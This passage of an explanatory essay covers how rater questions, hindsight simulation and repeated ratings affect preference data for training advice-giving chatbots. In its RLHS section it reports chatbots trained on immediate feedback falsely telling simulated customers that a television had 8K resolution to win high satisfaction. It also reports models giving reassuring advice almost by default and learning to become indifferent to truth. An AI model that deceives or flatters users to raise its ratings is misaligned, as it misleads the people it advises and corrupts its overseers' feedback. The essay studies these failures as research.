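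| Trained people, then switched games | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changed the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers worked well, although the researchers never told people to use them. The researchers could calculate these numbers only because they had written the scoring rules. Developers have no comparable number to display for how much regret a café reply will cause.

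Training also worked in the original game. People learned to compute the quantity, studied a worked example, practised with corrections and then judged 50 pairs of drives. They also answered a question that named the quantity, such as which path had the highest "score so far", so the training may not explain all of the improvement.

A developer would want raters to carry the lesson over to tasks where nobody can supply the answers. To test this, the researchers trained people on the van and then had them judge a spaceship game with different points. The partial-return training carried over, but the regret training did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. The regret group found it harder to focus than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to work out the quantity, even though they agreed with their rule more. There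 was also less room for improvement, since untrained people already followed regret 73% of the time. Oddly, systems trained on the regret group's choices still reached near-optimal play more often than those trained on the control group's, but this is hard to interpret with only ten people in each group.

The last two rows matter most for chatbots, because a new question is the only one of the three changes that needs neither known rewards nor a course for raters. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not measurably move them towards regret. (The paper's summary table marks this question as improving accuracy, but the detailed figures show a slight fall.)

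The decision-making question did no better in the game with tunnels. Regret predicted 61.2% of choices, compared with 65.9% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. A third question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the van ended up. It did not clearly do so, but it unintentionally moved people towards regret on one of the two statistical measures.

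So wording made people more short-sighted but didn't reliably make them more far-sighted, perhaps partly because they were fairly far-sighted already. Regret predicted the control groups' choices better than partial return did in every experiment that tested both rules. People who are simply asked which option they prefer don't necessarily give a short-term answer, at least if they understand the game.

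The experiments with new questions were very small, and the researchers discarded the data of 33 of the 60 participants in the first, mostly for failing comprehension or attention checks. They also chose the wording by a vote among themselves, so a better question might work. The bigger limitation is that the experiments used grid games with known rewards, not chatbot replies. The players knew what a coin was worth and could count the squares to the destination, whereas someone rating advice about a café has to guess both how valuable the outcome would be and how it would come about.

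### What raters imagine will happen next

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people look ahead without being told to. In their account, a rater comparing two unfinished solutions to a maths problem imagines how each will continue and prefers the one that seems to be heading for the right answer. A more pessimistic rater might imagine a wrong turn and prefer the other. They base this on older psychological research about how people simulate the future and compare events with what might have been. They built a training method on the idea and report better results on maths and preference benchmarks. These results support the method, but they don't show what raters were thinking.

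If raters do imagine a continuation, their ratings should depend on who they think will carry it out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if a rater recommends it to a clumsy driver, the car may go over the edge.

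The experiment used videos from a driving simulator. Some participants first watched a car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, with a faster drive and a more cautious one in each pair. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes was more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the person who had seen the good driving. Neither group differed clearly from the control group. The researchers kept only answers given with extreme confidence and excluded 113 of the original 259 participants, so the size of the effect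 among ordinary raters is uncertain.

Raters with accurate beliefs about an agent do not always give the best feedback for training it. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent that moved at random half the time did better when its simulated raters knew this than when they assumed it was perfect, but the reverse was true for an agent that moved at random only 10% of the time.

The consequences of personal advice depend on how the user acts on it. A rater who pictures the user as a thrifty, experienced cook will predict a better future for the café than a rater who pictures a bored accountant. Asking about consequences could therefore make ratings depend more on the rater's picture of the user, which may have little basis in the transcript. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations. For advice, the equivalent would be to tell raters about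 the user's savings and experience, if the user agrees to share them.

### Naming an abstract goal

"Better off" is also vague. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Repeating the question wouldn't expose the problem, because each rater can apply their own meaning consistently. Similarly, some raters will take "better off" to mean richer and others calmer, so their disagreement about the café may look like a disagreement about the replies.

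A rater may also have no opinion about what the user's life will be like in a month, but will give one if the form requires it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when people can say "I don't know". Anyone trying the new wording should offer that option and count how often raters choose it.

Even when people agree on a goal, it may be unclear which features of a reply they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied this in an existing set of 29,347 replies from 21 models. The 1,396 participants had first said how important seven qualities were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative, and then rated replies from 1 to 100.

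Chen and colleagues compared each person's stated priorities with their ratings, measuring each quality in more than one way. One measure counted features of the text: numbers and capitalised words for factuality, and phrases of caution for safety. Another was how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the reply. On average, stated priorities did not predict how much people rewarded the text features (a coefficient of 0.00 rating points), but they did predict how much people rewarded the perceived qualities (0.85 points). For example, people who put factuality first tended to give higher ratings to models that others found factual, but not to replies with more numbers and capitalised words.

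People may still have been right about their own priorities, because most of the text features were poor measures of what readers perceived. Replies with cautious phrases, for instance, didn't tend to seem safer. Longer replies, however, seemed more factual, and replies with lists and headings seemed more helpful. Length also had the strongest association with ratings of any feature, though the survey had never asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher.

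People's concrete requests in earlier conversations predicted how much weight they gave length in later ratings. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave it less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven abstract qualities did not predict this.

Raters told to choose the reply that leaves the user better off may choose the one that *seems* beneficial. A reward model receives only the text, so it may learn to score long replies with headings as more beneficial. More concrete questions could reduce the problem. For the café, a developer could ask raters whether the reply mentions the main financial risk and whether it tells the user what to check before resigning. But whoever writes these questions must already know which features of advice lead to good outcomes, and the developer was hoping to learn that from the raters.

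Chen and colleagues did not give people different instructions, so their study cannot show what new wording would do. Their data also come from late-2023 models. The 21 models' reputations for the seven qualities were very similar, which makes it harder to tell the qualities apart.

### Trying the wording on advice

Two studies have asked raters of AI advice something close to the new question. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 161 people with jobs such as teaching, counselling or human resources. Each read two Reddit posts by people struggling with self-discipline and ranked four replies to each: two popular human comments, one reply from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5. They ranked the replies first by overall effectiveness and then by long-term impact. The second ranking came with the instruction "Imagine they follow this advice consistently over the next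 few months."

The AI replies won in both rankings, by a wider margin in the long-term one. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about level overall, and GPT-4o's lead on long-term impact was not statistically significant. In a follow-up, 49 raters compared human comments and GPT-4o replies that an AI had edited. A human comment edited by the AI alone came first overall but third for long-term impact, where an edited GPT-4o reply came first. The researchers report no significance test for this reversal.

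The same raters answered both questions. They ranked four replies before getting the long-term question, so they may have felt that a different answer was expected. The instruction to imagine that people follow the advice also removes much of the difficulty. A plan to get up at five every morning looks excellent if raters assume the person does it for months, although the instructions also told them to consider motivation.

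In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) asked 178 raters what an advice seeker would want now, and what would help the seeker make progress even if it was less comforting. The two questions gave almost the same result. Raters put models trained to imitate human advice above an ordinary assistant in 23–25% of rankings on the first question and 25–26% on the second. The imitations were often cynical or enabled bad behaviour, so raters may have thought their advice poor in both the short and the long term.

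The questions produced different results in a second study with 159 raters, after the researchers had trained a model to vary its approach and then to write better replies. Raters expected this model to give more long-term help than the ordinary assistant, but ranked the two about equally for what the seeker would want now. They also saw more potential for harm in the new model's replies. The question's wording therefore seems to matter most when both replies are competent and one is less comforting. The phrase "even if it is less comforting" may have contributed to the difference, since it is close to an instruction about which kind of reply to favour.

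Changing the question also doesn't let raters choose a reply that no model has written. In the same paper, three leading models gave reassuring advice in 91–99.8% of cases, compared with 46% for human commenters. When the ordinary assistant wrote six replies to someone who needed a constructive challenge, at least one provided it in only 7.9% of cases. If both café replies are warm encouragement, raters asked about next month can only choose the better-written encouragement.

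### Why the predictions may be wrong

People tend to overestimate how much events will affect their feelings. Psychologists call these predictions *affective forecasts*. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or being refused tenure, a permanent post. On a seven-point scale, they predicted a gap of about 2.5 points between the two outcomes. Among former assistant professors who had already been through the decision, the gap was about half a point. Most of the difference came from assistant professors overestimating how bad a refusal would feel.

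These were different people, so some of the discrepancy may reflect who stayed in touch with the university. Some may also come from the wording. In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues argued that people asked how happy they will be after an event often answer how they will feel *about the event*. Levine's participants predicted their feelings about an election result or an exam grade, and they were quite accurate when later asked how they felt about the same thing. They were inaccurate when the later question was about their feelings in general. This is a problem for the new wording, because "better off in a month" is a question about life in general. A rater who thinks only about the café may forget that other parts of the user's life, such as family, health and leisure, will also matter.

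Predicting consequences is hard even for users, who don't know, for example, what their rent will be in two years. It is harder for paid annotators, who have to predict how a reply will affect a stranger's life from a few lines of text. The reply can also distort the prediction, for example by overstating the chance of success. Telling raters to think like an expert doesn't give them the missing facts.

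### The café a month from now

The new wording might still favour the encouraging reply. A month after reading reply A, the user may have resigned and be happily choosing tiles, whereas after reply B they may be at the same desk, slightly disappointed. A rater who foresees both outcomes correctly should choose A, because a month is too short for the rent to become a problem.

Asking about two years gets closer to what matters, but makes the prediction harder. Take the invented values used earlier: +10 for a successful café, −10 for a failed one and 0 for keeping the job. Suppose reply A raises the chance that the user opens the café from 20% to 60%, compared with reply B. If $p$ is the chance that the café succeeds, the expected benefit of giving A instead of B is

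$$0.4 \times \big(10p - 10(1-p)\big) = 8p - 4$$

A rater who thinks 80% of such cafés succeed gets +2.4 and chooses A, while one who thinks 40% succeed gets −0.8 and chooses B. The choice changes at 50%, however strongly A influences the user. Both raters are considering the consequences conscientiously, and they disagree only about how often such cafés succeed.

If 70 of 100 raters believe that most such cafés succeed, A wins 70% of the comparisons and its lead in the reward model is 0.85. That is smaller than its lead of 1.39 when raters judged on first impressions, but training would still favour A. This pair is an easy case because reply B contains the closure figures, and a rater who reads both replies can use them to judge A's encouragement. When neither reply contains the relevant fact, the new wording gives raters a reason to want it, but they can get it only if they have time to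 look it up.

### The test that is missing

No published study appears to have compared such wordings on chatbot replies and then checked which one led raters to choose the replies that left users better off. The driving-game experiments had a correct answer but did not involve chatbots. The advice studies used chatbots but measured only what raters expected to happen.

To test this, a developer could have raters judge the same pairs of replies under both questions, then keep only the pairs where the raters' preference changes with the question. New users with similar requests would get one of the two replies at random, and a month later the developer would check whether, for example, they had completed the task or reversed their decision. If the better reply improved the outcome by 0.2 standard deviations (an invented figure), the test would need only about 400 users in each group, by the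 rule of thumb $16/d^2$.

Including every request would require many more users. If the two questions led to different replies for only one request in ten, the average effect would be a tenth as large, and each group would need a hundred times as many users.

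## Showing raters an outcome before they rate

Raters who judge advice before seeing its outcome have to guess how it will turn out. A developer could instead ask for a *hindsight rating*, which a rater gives after learning the outcome, real or simulated. Real outcomes are slow to arrive, and collecting them means letting some people act on bad advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore had an AI model simulate outcomes, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.

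### From a conversation to a simulated outcome

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) and would like to pay as little as possible. A shop's chatbot has the product details, but the customer doesn't. In ordinary training, the two talk and the customer then rates the chatbot. Hindsight simulation puts two more steps before the rating:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot.
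2. The customer buys one of three televisions, or none.
3. A *world model*, an AI model that predicts events, simulates the result. For example, the television arrives and doesn't have 8K.
4. The customer rates the chatbot, knowing the result.

The developer then trains on these ratings in the usual way. The television purchase doesn't have to be real, and an AI model can play the customer, as one did throughout Liang and colleagues' training.

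### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let $s$ stand for the facts, such as which televisions have 8K, and $z$ for the customer's state of mind when the conversation ends. $EU(s,z)$ is how well things will go on average if the facts are $s$ and the customer acts as $z$ leads them to. In slightly simplified notation, Liang and colleagues define

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

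*Foresight value* is how well the customer expects things to go, given their current beliefs about the facts ($b$). *Hindsight value* is how well things go on average when the facts come from the world model ($P^W$).

Take a case close to one in the paper. Television B is the cheapest, but its listing doesn't give the resolution. Television C costs more and has 8K. Suppose that a cheap 8K television is worth +10 to the customer, a dearer one +8 and one without 8K −10, and that the world model gives B a 30% chance of having 8K. (These numbers are invented.)

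| Chatbot's reply | Customer buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B has 8K" | B | +10 | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 |
| "C has 8K; B's listing doesn't say" | C | +8 | +8 |

An immediate rating follows foresight value, so training on it rewards the false reply. Ratings of simulated results follow hindsight value, which a reply can raise only by changing what the customer does. Praising B's picture more warmly would not raise these ratings, because the customer is already buying B and the 30% comes from the world model.

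The argument assumes that the facts the world model uses are independent of the chatbot's reply. If the world model's prompt included the claim that B has 8K, the model might treat it as true and simulate a delighted customer, and training would again reward lying. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

That is easy in a shop, which has a list of product details. It is harder with the user who wants to open a café, because much of the information a simulator needs, such as the user's savings and experience, may appear only in the conversation. A developer could pass on the user's messages without the assistant's, but by the tenth message the user may be repeating figures that the assistant supplied. The assumption also covers only the facts, so a customer who has just learned that the television lacks 8K may still rate a charming chatbot leniently.

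The length of the simulation matters as well. The hindsight value of one particular course of events is a sum over the steps after the conversation ends at time $k$:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r$ is how good each step is for the user, given the facts and the user's action $a_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Liang and colleagues prove that if a simulation stops after $N$ steps, the error in the estimated difference between two replies is at most $\gamma^{N+1}$ times the largest possible difference. If the weight falls by 1% a day, the error could be up to 73% of that maximum for a 30-day simulation and 2.5% for a one-year simulation. A one-step simulation can reveal a missing feature, but not a rent increase in the café's second year.

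### Training in a simulated shop

The shopping task covered ten kinds of product, each with eight features and a price. A listing could state that a product had a feature, state that it didn't, or leave this unspecified. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, simulated a customer who talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and said which shop's service they preferred. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each of the two smaller models they trained as chatbots. They built two more tasks the same way, one for choosing a restaurant and one for choosing an online course.

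The comparison group, which the paper calls RLHF, also learned from an AI judge. The two kinds of training differed in whether the judge knew the result, so the experiments isolate the effect of hindsight but provide little evidence about human raters.

To measure how customers fared, the researchers calculated a "true utility" from the purchase:

$$\text{true utility} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the product is suitable} \end{cases}$$

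Paying $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 therefore scores 0.77. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B trained with DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, and with PPO, which is reinforcement learning with a reward model. Satisfaction is the simulated customers' average rating, rescaled so that the highest possible rating is 1.

| Algorithm | Judge's feedback in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
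|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After a result from a weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate feedback gave satisfaction ratings near the top of the scale, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. One of these chatbots told a customer that a television had 8K resolution, although the listing didn't include its resolution. The corresponding chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the cheapest television that definitely had 8K.

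In the last row, the world model was the small model behind the chatbot itself. Most of the benefit remained, although this model simulated results less accurately. But a poor shopping simulator can still get the main thing right, that customers dislike products without the feature they asked for.

Some of the difference carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 44% before this training, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training with hindsight. The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which reuses the shopping data along with other tests, supports the diagnosis with its finding that RLHF made models markedly more indifferent to the truth. It doesn't test hindsight training, and no other team appears to have published a replication.

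### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the Llama-3-8B chatbot on 200 people in the United States, with half using each version. Each participant saw a list of products with hidden features and a requirement, such as "must have 8K resolution". They could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, or decide whether to buy a product. The trained models had generated the chatbot's answers in advance. After deciding, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

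| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

A developer looking only at the immediate ratings would see no real difference between the two chatbots. But the second ratings differ by more than a point, and the returns are consistent with that difference. Immediate ratings also correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not measurably for the one trained on immediate feedback. How much a developer can trust momentary judgments may therefore depend on whether earlier training has already taught the model to inflate them.

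The result is clear, but the study tested hindsight in an easy case. The researchers had told participants what they needed, so someone who received a television without 8K hardly had to think before marking the chatbot down. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, which left little time to reconsider anything else. The study brought participants closer to an ideal adviser only by giving them one more piece of information, without adding any deliberation.

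People also tested only the finished chatbots, while an AI judge supplied the ratings that trained them. To check that the judge was a fair substitute, the researchers gave each of ten training scenarios to 30 people, and the judge agreed with the majority's choice of shop in all ten. That is reassuring, but a judge that agreed with majorities 80% of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in nine attempts.

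### Products the customer never sees

In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A, and would have found on delivery that its racks did adjust.

That purchase scores 0.81 for true utility, but the simulated result gives the customer no reason to complain. The customer sees only the product they bought, so they can detect a lie about A but not an omission about B. Liang and colleagues call this *partial hindsight*. Their alternative, *oracle hindsight*, gives the rater the full set of facts.

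Users who stay in their jobs after a discouraging reply also have only partial hindsight, since they never learn how their café would have done. A simulation has an advantage over waiting for real outcomes because it can show the rater what happens to the same user in both cases, opening the café and keeping the job. However, the simulated outcomes may not be accurate.

### Outside the shop

In all three tasks, the user arrives with a fixed requirement, makes one choice, and then learns a fact that settles whether the choice was right. Nobody has shown that the method works for questions about grief, careers or friendship, where at least one of these features is missing.

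A person whose mother has died may not be deciding anything, so there is no action whose result could be simulated. Someone choosing a career may not know what they want from it, and the conversation may change what they want. Advice about a friendship affects two people, and a quarrel that looks like a bad outcome at first may turn out months later to have saved the friendship. Liang and colleagues accept that simulations of multi-stage situations will need to adapt as events unfold, and that users with different tolerance for risk will value the same result differently.

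Even in customer service, a checkable outcome can leave out much of what people care about. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an AI agent that handled flights and shop orders. An automatic check compared the final state of the database with the expected one. Of the conversations that failed this check, participants rated 70.6% as successful, and of those that passed, they rated a third as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

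For personal advice, Anderson and colleagues suggest comparing whole conversations by their outcomes and preferring those that lead to less regret or greater clarity. They call this the most expensive kind of training signal, because somebody has to gather the outcomes over time. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest training a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part. The model would still need some real outcomes to learn from, and platforms rarely find out whether a conversation changed what the user did.

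### Good advice that turns out badly

Knowing the outcome can also distort a rating. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the quality of thinking behind medical decisions, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same in both versions.

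Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. This is *outcome bias*, in which people let the result affect their view of a decision even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was.

Each student judged both versions of a case, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it. A rater who sees one simulated result has no earlier answer to repeat. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) ran the bypass case with 692 people who each read a single version, and found a large effect of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The bias appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count (0.64, with a wide confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.08). The participants also knew about the 8%, so telling hindsight raters the odds, or reminding them to ignore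 luck, is unlikely to be enough.

Judging by results is sometimes reasonable, as Baron and Hershey stress. If the decision maker knew things that the judge doesn't, a bad result is evidence that the decision maker ignored or concealed something. In the shopping study, the chatbot had the product details, so a customer who receives the wrong television has learned that the chatbot misled them or guessed. But if a user gets an honest reply about a café, and the café fails because roadworks close the street for a year, the user has learned nothing about the quality of the reply and will probably mark it down anyway.

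### One outcome or the average of many

Suppose a user has a job offer, and the assistant advises asking for more pay. This works four times in five, and the user then rates the advice 8 out of 10. Otherwise the employer withdraws the offer, and the user rates the advice 1. The average rating is $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 1 = 6.6$. A cautious reply that advises accepting the offer as it stands always gets the same rating. The table compares the two replies when that rating is 6 and when it is 7. All the numbers are invented.

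| Rating for accepting | Comparisons won by asking for more, one simulated outcome each | Average rating for asking for more | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 6.6 | Asking for more |
| 7 | 80% | 6.6 | Accepting |

When raters see one simulated outcome per comparison, a fifth of them rate the bolder advice lower because of bad luck. This does little harm in the first row, because raters still prefer the bolder advice 80% of the time and the reward model scores it 1.39 higher. Bad luck averages out over a large set of comparisons.

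In the second row, the win rate and the lead are the same as in the first, but they favour the reply that is worse on average. Wins and losses measure how often the advice fails but not how badly, so training on single outcomes can teach an assistant to recommend gambles that usually succeed but occasionally ruin someone.

If the developer averages the ratings over enough simulated outcomes before comparing the replies, the comparison gives the right result in every row. The second row needs a fair number of outcomes because its gap is only 0.4, while single ratings of the bolder advice have a standard deviation of 2.8. An average of 100 ratings is typically off by about 0.28, and an average of 400 by about 0.14. A simulator can produce 400 outcomes, although a real user gets only one.

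### When the simulator is wrong

Averaging removes luck but doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator overestimates how often asking for more pay succeeds, putting it at nine times in ten, the average for asking rises from its true value of 6.6 to 7.3, above the 7 for accepting. Running the simulator 4,000 times would make the 7.3 look more precise without correcting it.

Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to manipulate the world model's errors, since these don't depend on what the chatbot says. This is correct for false claims, but the chatbot can still learn to steer users towards whatever the world model overrates. For example, a world model trained mainly on success stories about small businesses would reward encouraging people to open cafés, much as an optimistic rater would. It would also make the same mistake about every user, whereas optimistic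 raters differ from one another.

Current user simulators have a consistent bias towards being too easy to please. Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 people with 31 AI models playing the same customers. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and stay polite, and they seldom pushed back. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined closely as a rater, was also more likely than people to say it would use the agent again, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

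More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, so better models may not solve this by themselves. In a small trial, when the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences they had found, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The bias also varies between groups of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. A developer who relied on one simulator might therefore train an assistant that suits some users' reactions much better than others'.

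These studies cover how people behave in a conversation, but hindsight simulation also has to cover what happens to them later. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of everyday life in which actions have delayed consequences at work and at home. In one 60-day run, it produced more meaningful threads of events than four simpler methods, according to the researchers' evaluator, and fewer near-identical actions. These results measure coherence, and a simulation in which the café thrives could be coherent but wrong.

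Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. A person can repeat a customer-service task in a few minutes, but to check a simulated year in a café, a developer would have to follow some real café owners for a year.

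## Asking people to rate again later

A developer who can wait can ask the same person about the same reply again, a week or a year later, instead of simulating the outcome. This *re-rating* may come from a paid annotator who reads the two café replies again, or from a user who has spent a year working in the café. Only the user has learned how the advice worked out. Nearly all published repeat ratings, however, come from people judging the same text or case twice, so they mainly show how much answers vary when nothing has happened between the two ratings.

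### Ten people, three days apart

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal facts about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 51 times (68%).

It is tempting to read the other 32% as second thoughts. But suppose that raters never change their minds and simply pick the wrong reply one time in five, through haste or a slip. Their two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

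$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$$

So careless raters with fixed opinions would produce exactly the observed figure. More generally, an error rate of $e$ gives an agreement rate of $1-2e(1-e)$, so the error rate can be calculated from the agreement rate. Participants chose the same side again 74% of the time when they had called one reply "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", which correspond to error rates of 15% and 29%. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to build and test their reward model.

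These numbers are rough because they come from only 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The scale also had a middle option, so a participant who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as disagreeing even though they hadn't switched sides.

Slips of this kind do limited damage in training. If every rater prefers reply A but errs one time in five, A still wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model still scores it higher. Repeating the question helps a little, since the majority of three answers is wrong only about 10% of the time if the slips are independent. But a developer can get the same benefit without waiting by asking three raters once each.

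### Telling a change of mind from a slip

To separate the two, a developer can randomly assign some raters to repeat their comparisons after a month and others, as a control group, after an hour. If both groups make slips at the same rate, any extra disagreement in the month group comes from the longer delay.

The extra disagreement understates how many people have changed their minds. Suppose again that raters err one time in five. Someone whose opinion has reversed still gives matching answers 32% of the time, because one of the two answers may be a slip. If a share $c$ of raters have really changed sides, the expected agreement is

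$$0.68(1-c) + 0.32c = 0.68 - 0.36c$$

An agreement rate of 68% after an hour and 59% after a month means that a quarter of the raters have changed sides, although the rate fell by only nine points.

If the delay is very short, raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, as many students did in the bypass-surgery experiment. The control group then looks too consistent, and more people seem to have changed their minds because of the month's delay than actually did. Hiding the repeated pairs among new ones and swapping the left and right items makes raters less likely to repeat an answer from memory.

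The other check is whether the changes mostly run in one direction. Suppose that 1,000 raters compare an encouraging reply with a cautious one, and 320 give a different answer the second time. If these are all slips, about 160 should move each way, even if most raters prefer encouragement, because a slip is as likely in the first answer as in the second. If 220 move towards caution and 100 towards encouragement, slips alone don't explain the changes, because the difference of 120 is far larger than the 18 or so that chance would typically produce.

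This check works only if the developer re-asks people from both groups, those who chose encouragement and those who chose the other reply. Suppose that half of the raters really prefer each reply. Of the 500 who choose encouragement the first time, only 340 will choose it again, and the other 160 will switch purely because of slips. A developer who re-asks only these 500 will wrongly conclude that 160 people stopped preferring encouragement, and will miss the 160 who switched to it. For the same reason, a later survey sent only to users who pressed thumbs-up will find some disappointment even if nobody has changed their mind.

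The direction check also misses changes that cancel out. If half the users' cafés thrive and half fail, many users may revise their opinion of the advice without changing the average rating. Comparison with the short-delay group would reveal these changes.

When users rate a response again after a month, their ratings may change because they have had time to think or because they have learned how things turned out. A developer can separate these two effects when users learn the outcome on a known date. For example, if an assistant helped with a job application, half of the users could rate its help again the day before the employer replies and the other half the day after. Any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from learning the outcome.

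### Harder questions, less stable answers

Larger studies of repeat answers have used moral questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past drinking. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

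On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. By the formula above, that corresponds to about 89% agreement for the most stable pair and 68% for the least stable. Answers were most stable when almost every feature favoured the same patient. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), found similar rates of 10–18% for controversial cases.

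People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent. This may be because they spend longer on cases where they are torn, not because thinking longer makes them inconsistent. Either way, the result gives reason to doubt that slower ratings will automatically be more settled.

Keswani and colleagues also found signs of gradual change. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models' predictions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about or because they were getting tired. A developer would want to follow a considered view and ignore the effects of fatigue, but the choices look the same in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons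 as well.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same chatbot reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. The researchers attribute 25 of the cases to people having no real opinion, and 14 to opinions that people made up on the spot. Because they selected only cases with large differences, their sample can't be used to estimate how often ratings change this much.

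Inconsistency may also bias the average. In a separate set of harm ratings, people who judged similar prompts less consistently rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The limits of the scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

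### Two years later

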